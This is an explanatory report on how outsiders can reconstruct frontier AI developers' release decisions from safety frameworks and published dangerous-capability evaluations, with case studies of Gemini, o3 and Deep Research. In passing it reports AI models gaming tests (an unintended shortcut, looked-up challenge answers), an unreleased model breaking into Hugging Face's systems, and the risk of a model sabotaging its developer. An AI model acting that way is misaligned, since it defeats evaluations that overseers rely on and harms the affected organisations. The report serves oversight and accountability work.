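# Reconstructing AI release decisions from published evaluation results

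## What developers publish about a release decision, and who tries to reconstruct it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone do severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. They then publish some of the results with a conclusion about the risk. Researchers, watchdog groups and outside reviewers try to work out how the company got from the results to the conclusion, but a step is often missing from the published reasoning.

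When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, for example, part of the safety testing measured the model's ability to do AI research, since a model that could do the work of AI researchers might advance the field faster than institutions can adapt. The company used tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that each take a human engineer several hours, and scaled the scores so that a human-written reference solution counts as 1. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27, up from 1.04 for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. One task was to make a training script run faster. The script initially took 300 seconds; the human reference solution cut that to 94 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47.

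The verdict beside these numbers is "CCLs not reached". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a CCL, or critical capability level, as a level of ability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The only reason the company gives for the verdict is that the average score, 1.27, is below the "alert threshold", which it sets below the CCL so that it can notice a model approaching that level before it gets there. The card does not give the threshold. For more detail it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes the earlier model as "substantially below the alert threshold" and also gives no number. Readers therefore cannot tell what score would have been too high.

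The verdict may well be correct. One of the two CCLs at issue is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost, and doing well on a few self-contained tasks falls far short of that. When the company tested Gemini 3 Pro, it gave the model 16 attempts at each task and, on most tasks, kept the best one, so a score above 1 does not necessarily mean that the model beats an engineer on an ordinary try. But Google DeepMind had explained in 2025 that it trusts RE-Bench here because the tasks cover only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on them is unlikely to accelerate the field much. That argument applies only to low scores. An average above the human reference is not obviously low, and the company did not offer a new argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained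 that readers got a quick summary and no details.

### The documents and their vocabulary

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make a model available to outsiders, either widely or to a limited group. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model before or without public release. This use can carry its own risks, so Google DeepMind (2025) extended its pre-launch safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities.

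A company sets out its rules for release decisions in its safety framework, a published document that links levels of dangerous ability to safeguards and to release. The framework covers all of the company's most capable models, while a system card, which some developers call a model card, covers a single model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes these cards as public documentation of safety testing for newly deployed models, useful partly because third parties can scrutinise the methods. Practice varies, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to separate safety reports for full results and to the model cards for summaries. In a risk report, a developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, notes that risk reports cover more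 than a single release and include models that the company uses only internally.

The most demanding document is the safety case, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer has to start by assuming the system is unsafe, then argue that it is safe enough. Test results alone do not meet this definition, however many there are, because someone still has to explain why they are enough.

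### Seven steps from threat to release

A complete account of a release decision would cover the threat model, capability threshold, evaluation and elicitation, result, determination, safeguards, and release itself. The cyberattack part of Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro is much fuller than the AI research row above and illustrates what each step has to contain.

A threat model describes who might use the model to cause harm, how they might do it, and how severe the harm could be. For example, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years and broke each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. It then asked specialists what each phase had cost and estimated how much of the work AI could take over. Without a threat model, an outsider cannot tell whether a test measures an ability that matters.

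The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or not proceed. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. "Sufficient" and "severe" do not translate into a test score, so the developer also has to say what observation would count as crossing the threshold. The newsletter Frontier Risk made this complaint about a later version of the company's rules. Its *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company never explains what separates "significant" from "severe" harm in practice, although that word is the only difference between two of the thresholds.

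The next item is the dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help cause severe harm. Readers need to know both the tasks and the elicitation, meaning the effort testers made to bring out the model's full ability through tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt worked. It also supplied new tools, including web search, and warned that the results were therefore not directly comparable with those of older models. Such openness about settings is rare across the field, not only in safety testing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results for AI models of all sorts and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat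 the measurement.

Readers need a comparison to interpret a result. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google DeepMind's established set, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. (It used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11. The company's experts thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcut, and counted them.) Many tests of this sort are rule-out evaluations, in which testers take a low score to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A score this high rules out very little, and the set was close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates safe from dangerous ones. Google DeepMind had anticipated this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from end to end.

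On that basis the company determined that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL for cyberattacks, though it had passed the alert threshold. A determination is a developer's formal statement that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. To follow one, an outsider needs the reasoning that connects it to the result, and the best evidence of that reasoning is a statement of what other result would have changed the developer's mind. The company does not say whether three completed attacks out of 13 would have been enough, or even ten. A developer that is unsure can also make a precautionary designation, treating the model as if it had reached the threshold without claiming to have shown that it has.

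Safeguards come after the determination. In an adequate account, the developer matches each safeguard to a route to harm and reports how well it withstood attacks. Google DeepMind lists query filters, training against harmful answers, and regular attempts by internal and outside testers to break both. It assesses that the cyber safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed" but publishes no success rate for them.

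The last step is the decision, including who made it, under which rule, and for what kind of release. The rule for Gemini 3 Pro is clear enough, since Google found the model acceptable for deployment because it had reached no CCL. Google addresses who made the decision in one sentence, writing that the launch went "through Google's internal decision making processes".

### Stated, inferable, missing

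Each step gets one of three grades, because few steps like these are simply present or absent. A step is *stated* if the developer wrote it down, *inferable* if a careful reader can work it out from what the developer wrote, and *missing* otherwise. This report uses the grades as shorthand for the cases that follow, and neither the developers nor their auditors use them. The grades for Gemini 3.1 Pro and AI research are below, with the older report filling gaps in the card.

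| Step | What Google DeepMind published | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Four routes to harm, in the Gemini 3 Pro report | Stated |
| Capability threshold | Two CCLs in words; no figure for the alert threshold | CCLs stated, alert threshold missing |
| Evaluation and elicitation | The name of the test; attempts and time limits for Gemini 3 Pro only | Inferable |
| Result | An average of 1.27, and one task in detail | Stated |
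| Determination | "CCLs not reached", with no score that would have changed it | Conclusion stated, reasoning missing |
| Safeguards | None for this risk, as one would expect below a CCL | Inferable |
| Release | The channels of distribution; the rule only in the older report | Rule inferable, decision-makers missing |

A grade of "missing" applies only to the document, since the company may have done the work and kept it internal. Sometimes it has good reason to, because a precise description of which biological tasks a model can do would interest people who want to misuse it. Samadi makes a similar distinction in an audit method that scores public safety claims from 0 to 4 in eight categories. The method gives a document little or no credit for work that readers cannot see, but it can give partial credit for a redaction if the developer explains what it withheld and why. Samadi also reports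 confidence in the evidence separately from the quality of the documentation, which is sensible because a well-organised card can rest on tests that nobody outside the company has checked.

### Two ways to argue that a release is safe

A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning that the system could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried, or if somebody tried with its help. The developer can also accept that the model has or might have the ability, and argue that safeguards contain it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in the version published two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, sets out both arguments. A model that reaches no threshold is acceptable for release because it "should not possess the capabilities required". A model that reaches a misuse threshold is acceptable if its weights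 (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure enough against theft and safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Inability arguments and arguments from safeguards fail for different reasons. An inability argument depends on the tests, so it fails if the elicitation was weak or the test was saturated, and it doesn't need evidence about safeguards. High scores don't weaken an argument from safeguards, because the developer already concedes that the model may be dangerous without them. The reader instead needs evidence that the filters hold against determined users and that nobody can steal the model. Meta made this second kind of argument in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). It reported that the model reached its "high risk" threshold before mitigations, and justified the release by saying that its safeguards reduced the residual risk to "moderate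 or lower".

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, developers came to rely on safeguards within about three months in 2025, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from denying dangerous capabilities to saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological ones. It can also be unclear whether a release depended on safeguards or on a lack of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind maintained that Gemini 3 Pro was below its thresholds for both biological and cyber harm, but launched it with safeguards against both as a precaution, so a reader cannot tell whether the company would have released the model without them.

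Under its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind may consider other public models when it judges residual risk, because one more release adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is reasonable, but an outsider can check it only if the company names the other models. For the risk that a model might itself undermine human control, the company also accepts the argument that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make its abilities dangerous.

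Both main arguments also rely on the threshold without justifying it. Buhl and colleagues argue that a real safety case has to justify the threshold by explaining why a system below it is safe enough to deploy. Without that explanation, a developer that shows its model falls below the threshold has shown only that it followed its own rules.

### Where the documents came from, and who reads them

These rules were voluntary at first. METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, and only seven addressed full elicitation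 of a model's capabilities. Legal duties followed from 2025, through the European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53.

At least two developers have also promised to publish their reasoning. Samadi reports that OpenAI's framework commits the company to release its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments, subject to redaction. Meta has said that its safety reports will explain the reasons for its deployment decisions. Outsiders who look for the missing steps are asking for information that these companies have said they would provide.

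At first, few people analyzed the evaluation results that companies published. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the launch post for the site AI Safety Claims Analysis, described the site as approximately the only analysis of companies' dangerous capability tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on AI Lab Watch, an older site by the same critic, objects that companies usually fail to explain why strong results indicate safety. METR tests models itself and also compares companies' safety frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has a panel of experts grade companies in its AI Safety Index. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether companies keep the safety promises they have published.

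## Finding the rule that was in force when the model was released

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer followed its own rules needs the version that applied on the release date, which is often not the newest one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put five versions of its safety framework into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It reworded capability thresholds in April, May and July, so a reader who checks a model released in March against the July text is using the wrong thresholds.

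### Collecting the documents

The search starts with the system card, because the developer publishes it with the model. The framework version in force is the one with the latest effective date before the release. Anthropic keeps a public list of every version since September 2023, with redlined copies showing the changes in smaller revisions (Anthropic, 2026). If a developer has no such list, an archived copy of its website may be enough.

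A risk report may not exist yet on the day of release. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, not one for each model. The company also promises a separate analysis if, between reports, it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a smaller release, the system card may be the only document about the model for months. The risk report that later covers it may include information the company did not have when it decided to release the model.

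OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. The older Preparedness Framework is the text to read first, because OpenAI still calls it the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The relevant parts of the framework are the capability threshold, the safeguards that go with it, the person or body that decides, and any clause that lets the company depart from the rule. Important details can be in footnotes and appendices. OpenAI names its decision-maker in an appendix, and Anthropic once narrowed a security requirement by amending a footnote. A few words can also matter, as in the later dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. It also helps to compare the text with the previous version, since a company can meet a requirement either by doing the work or by changing the requirement.

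### Who decides, and by what standard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and applied to Claude Opus 4, released later that month. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model had to meet the ASL-2 Standard, a baseline that included usage rules, training against harmful answers and protection from opportunistic hackers. A model that crossed certain thresholds needed stricter ASL-3 safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

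A model could stay at ASL-2 if Anthropic determined that it was "sufficiently below" the thresholds. The company did not quantify "sufficiently". Staff wrote a report arguing that the model was far enough below the thresholds, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final determination. If they decided to deploy the model, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but they did not need approval from either.

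Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the level of concern. The company dropped the buffer in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large it should be. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Dropping a figure nobody could measure was fair, but it left outsiders with only the written argument to check. Anthropic did put the burden of proof on itself, since it had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below.

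OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has similar wording. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level it needs them during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not quantify "sufficiently". It also sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but the framework does not list them, and OpenAI reserves the right to weigh them against all the other evidence. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged this version clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that OpenAI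 never stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board may reverse a decision.

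Google DeepMind's rule is easier to find than information about who makes its release decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

| Framework | Standard for release | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | "Sufficiently below" the threshold, or ASL-3 safeguards in place | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives the decision, along with the trust |
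| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | An explanation of whether benefits justify the risks | The same two people | Must approve, along with the trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chief executive or a designated person | May reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | No threshold reached, or remaining risk acceptable | Not named | Unclear |

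### Clauses about competitors

Frameworks may also contain a clause about what the company can do if a rival is less careful. Like Google DeepMind's allowance for other public models, such a clause is based on the reasoning that strict safeguards prevent less harm once a similar model is available without them.

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in that area only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support the claim that it is still the more careful developer.

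Fortune (2025) described the change as covering the release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and reported that experts were split over the revised framework. The clause is narrower than that might suggest, since it concerns the level of safeguards and comes with conditions. The most useful condition for an outsider is that OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using the clause, which should leave a record each time. The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's gives less protection, because OpenAI could lower its own a long way and still meet it if the rival has almost none.

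OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other things. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement. But OpenAI promises to publish any context that was decisive for a deployment, so a reader should look in the system card for comparisons with other models.

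Most of the commitments in Anthropic's 2026 policy that depend on competitors would make the company more careful. They centre on "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and delay if necessary. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not commit to one.

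Anthropic can still defend a release by arguing that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it uses this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. These requirements make it easier to tell whether Anthropic relied on the comparison than if it had only referred to the state of the market in general terms.

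SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together over time. Each company could cite a competitor's last release to justify its own, and no single reduction in standards would look large.

### How the rules have moved

Anthropic's change of May 2025 shows why the date matters. The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop attackers, including Anthropic's own employees, from stealing a model's weights. A footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary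 access. AI Lab Watch pointed out that Anthropic made this change shortly before the standard first applied to one of its models.

Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the changelog. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and the company thought a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests) was a more likely cause than theft. It argued that the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. For the AI research threshold, it was concerned that a model might sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft. The argument about weapons is open to dispute, because one employee who leaked the weights could also give many people access to a model without safeguards. Either way, a reader who used version 2.1 to judge Claude Opus 4 would hold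 Anthropic to a promise it had already withdrawn.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a much larger change. Anthropic had previously promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

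When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it also said it wanted more transparency and accountability in its decisions. The new risk reports must explain the company's reasoning, including whether it believes that benefits justify the risks. Someone reconstructing a release now has more of that reasoning to read, but fewer fixed requirements to check it against.

The four later revisions are smaller, but some change a threshold. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified when it would conclude that AI was dramatically accelerating AI research. It would not draw that conclusion if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company reasoned that such a trend might continue without speeding up. It conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

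OpenAI's rules have also changed. Fortune reported that, before April 2025, the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work, and set out safeguards for releasing models at the High level. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it explained that safety would depend more on having the right safeguards as models became more capable.

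That version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that eleven days later OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. According to Axios, the framework mostly dates back to 2023.

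In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this incident and the evidence about Astra had added urgency to its work on safeguards. It also stressed to reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Axios gave no date for the new framework. Until OpenAI publishes that framework, version 2 is the text to check its releases against, even though the company has said that version 2 needs rewriting.

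### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tested how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers published each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons so that others could check their judgement.

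Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Earlier versions of the paper give different figures. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so standards that no AI company has reached do not fully explain the low scores. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the best existing practices would score 75 per cent.

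Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which also fits the problem with words like "sufficiently". The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat without a changelog. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

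In the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, not all of them about safety frameworks, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For their frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

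It also found that all four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line, and that some had made a pause depend on competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The institute wants Anthropic to reverse its change and adopt quantitative thresholds. Numbers would help outsiders, but applying them would still require judgment. Anthropic's threshold for AI research already includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and the company still has to judge what the rate is and how much of it to attribute to AI.

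### Releases with no document to check

Some developers have published no framework. The Future of Life Institute lists the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek among them, as well as France's Mistral. Often there are no published safety results for the model either. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them (3.6 per cent), The Indian Express reported. Nine of those 31 had a result available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models.

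SemiAnalysis counted results on toxicity, privacy and refusals as well as dangerous capabilities, so we may learn little about severe harm even from the 31. It found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests across cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though the companies may have run such tests privately. The count also goes back to 2021, two years before any AI company had published a safety framework. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

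## Tracing test results to the conclusion that a model is below a threshold

After finding the right version of the safety framework, the reader checks whether the test results support the developer's determination. If the developer places the model below a threshold, the reader records four things for each test: the result, the comparison the developer gives for it, the score that would have changed the conclusion, and the sentence that links the result to the conclusion.

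The score that would have changed the conclusion matters most, because if no score would have counted against the model, the test did not inform the decision. The sentence linking the results to the conclusion is usually short and often contains "therefore", "thus" or "given". Copying it word for word is safer than paraphrasing, which can easily add reasoning that the developer left out.

Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic behind AI Lab Watch, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic much the same questions in his June 2025 post about unexplained strong results, and kept further notes at AI Safety Claims Analysis. Three of his main examples were OpenAI's reasoning model o3; OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entries below come directly from OpenAI's o3 system card (2025), its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) and Google's *Gemini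 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

| Conclusion | Result | Comparison given | Score that would have changed it | How the developer joins them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 is below High in biology | Four written tests, with strong scores on most | Human scores on three of the four | Missing | It helps experts, who already know a lot, and is "on the cusp" of helping novices |
| o3 is below High in cybersecurity | 59% of professional-level challenges in 12 attempts; neither simulated network solved unaided | Older OpenAI models | Missing for the challenges, inferable for the networks | It needed solution code to get through the networks |
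| Deep Research is below High in cybersecurity | 70% of professional-level challenges with web access and 47% without, in 12 attempts | Older OpenAI models | Missing, though it must be above 70% | The scores fell short of the threshold, and the challenges are unlike real attacks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro is below the CCL for biological and similar weapons | Six multiple-choice scores; expert review of longer answers, with no scores | Older Gemini models | Missing | It does not reliably get a user through the hardest stages |
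| Gemini 2.5 Pro is below the CCLs for AI research | An average of 0.73 on RE-Bench | A human-written solution and human experts | Missing | It is far from human performance on a test that covers only part of the work |

### o3 and biology

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 had not reached the threshold, although several tests suggested it was "on the cusp" of doing so. OpenAI had used the same wording about Deep Research two months earlier, in February 2025.

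Stein-Perlman objected that o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of the four tests. The system card fully supports this for one, a virology test of 350 multiple-choice questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. On that test, o3 scored 59 per cent against a human average of 40. In a test of tacit knowledge, which people usually learn only by doing the work, o3 beat the 80th-percentile score among PhD experts (63 per cent) but not the experts' "consensus" score of 80 per cent.

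The remaining comparison supports his argument less well. OpenAI asked the models 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, to be answered in their own words, and gave the same questions to 19 scientists with PhDs. The median scientist scored 42 per cent. Only one version of o3 scored higher, and it had web access and had been trained to answer even unsafe requests. No version reached the consensus score of 54 per cent. The version that beat the median is still the most relevant, because the question is what the model can do once a user has got past its refusals, but "matched or outperformed" is a generous description of the whole test.

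The fourth test had no human comparison. It covered five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release. The versions of o3 and o4-mini without refusals scored above 20 per cent on each stage. OpenAI noted that the test was reaching saturation.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI compared o3 with experts, while its threshold is about novices. None of the four tests measured whether a novice could do more with the model than without it. The sentence that comes closest to linking the results to the conclusion is also about experts: "Because such experts already have significant domain expertise, this risk is limited." OpenAI could have made the plausible argument that written questions don't test manual skill, so a model can outscore a PhD scientist on them and still be unable to get a beginner through a laboratory procedure. But then a high score on these tests could not have shown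 that o3 had reached the High threshold, and readers would need to know what evidence could have.

The choice of test version also hid a real difference between two models. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti pointed out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on the virology test when OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a much harder version that asks for every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. SecureBio published this recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI did not ignore it.

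OpenAI's formal case for releasing o3 was that the model lacked the dangerous biological ability, so its framework did not require a report on biological safeguards. The company released o3 with some anyway, including a monitor that could block dangerous answers. When OpenAI replayed 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, the monitor missed four. OpenAI acknowledged that this test did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked.

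### Gemini 2.5 Pro and biology

In the first version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, dated 16 April 2025, Google wrote that it had tested the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results for dangerous capabilities and promised a report on them soon. Google named the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions, but later named no such body for Gemini 3 Pro.

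By 9 May the card included results. The six biology and chemistry scores came from multiple-choice tests, and Google compared them only with older Gemini models' scores, as Stein-Perlman said. Reed and his co-authors found human scores for the same tests and added them to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison somewhat favors the model because the humans took the harder version of the test.

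Google explained that the multiple-choice tests cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that cannot answer the questions is less likely to be dangerous. Like Google's argument about RE-Bench, this works only when the scores are low. Once Gemini did as well as experts, the tests could no longer support the conclusion that it was below the threshold, and Google had to rely on something else.

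Google relied on longer, open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, which specialists assessed without giving a numerical grade. Some were questions a beginner might ask, and others would normally take a PhD and years of experience to answer. Google concluded that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This connects the test results to the threshold, which concerns a "low-resourced actor" trying to cause mass casualties. But Google did not say how many stages there were or how many the model got through. It has good reason not to name the stages, since a list of the hardest steps would help people trying to cause such harm, though it could probably have given the numbers.

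### Deep Research, o3 and hacking

The hacking tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Stein-Perlman wrote that Deep Research solved 70 per cent of the professional-level challenges without internet access, but the original card gives 70 per cent as the score with web access and 47 per cent as the score without it.

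The mistake matters because the challenges were public, and OpenAI found many attempts in which the model had looked up the hidden text or a crucial step in a published solution. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the single-try success rate on professional-level challenges fell from 29.6 to 17.7 per cent, about the same as without web access. The 47 per cent is therefore the better guide to how the model would do against a system nobody has written about.

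Stein-Perlman's main objection still holds after the correction. OpenAI determined that Deep Research was below its High threshold even on the most generous count, which included attempts with looked-up solutions. The threshold must therefore have been above 70 per cent at the time, but OpenAI did not publish it. The company explained that it gave high scores limited weight because a challenge participant knows that a weakness exists and gets a hint about how to begin, while a real attacker has to find several weaknesses, combine them and avoid detection. It said it would build more realistic tests.

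OpenAI tested o3 on two simulated networks in April. One imitated the network of a small online shop, and the other was simpler, with two computers. The model had to plan an attack, find the weaknesses and use them in the right order. Neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini could complete either network alone or with hints, although both succeeded when testers supplied part of the solution as code. OpenAI wrote that it "thus" did not consider the models a high risk for autonomous operations. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, also tested o3 and found that it solved none of four hard challenges.

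This reasoning is the most complete in the table because a reader can infer that an unaided success would have counted against the model. It applies better to attacks the model carries out alone than to those in which it helps a person. Stein-Perlman quoted the network result but answered it with Deep Research's score on the capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI built Deep Research on an early version of o3, but a good score on isolated puzzles does not contradict a failure on a whole network. His criticism is stronger for Deep Research than for o3.

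He was less critical of Google's cyber results, which he thought were low enough to suggest that the company was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's new test and passed the company's alert threshold for helping with attacks. For Claude Opus 4, he found that Anthropic had left out part of the result. The company had named a group of simulated networks as a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but reported only that the model achieved "generally higher performance" on them than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of the three.

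### Why weak elicitation breaks the argument

A low score is evidence that a model is safe only if a dangerous model would have scored higher. If the testers withheld a tool that real users have, or let the model give up early, a dangerous model might have done just as badly. A high score is more reliable evidence, because the model has shown at least that much ability even if the set-up was poor.

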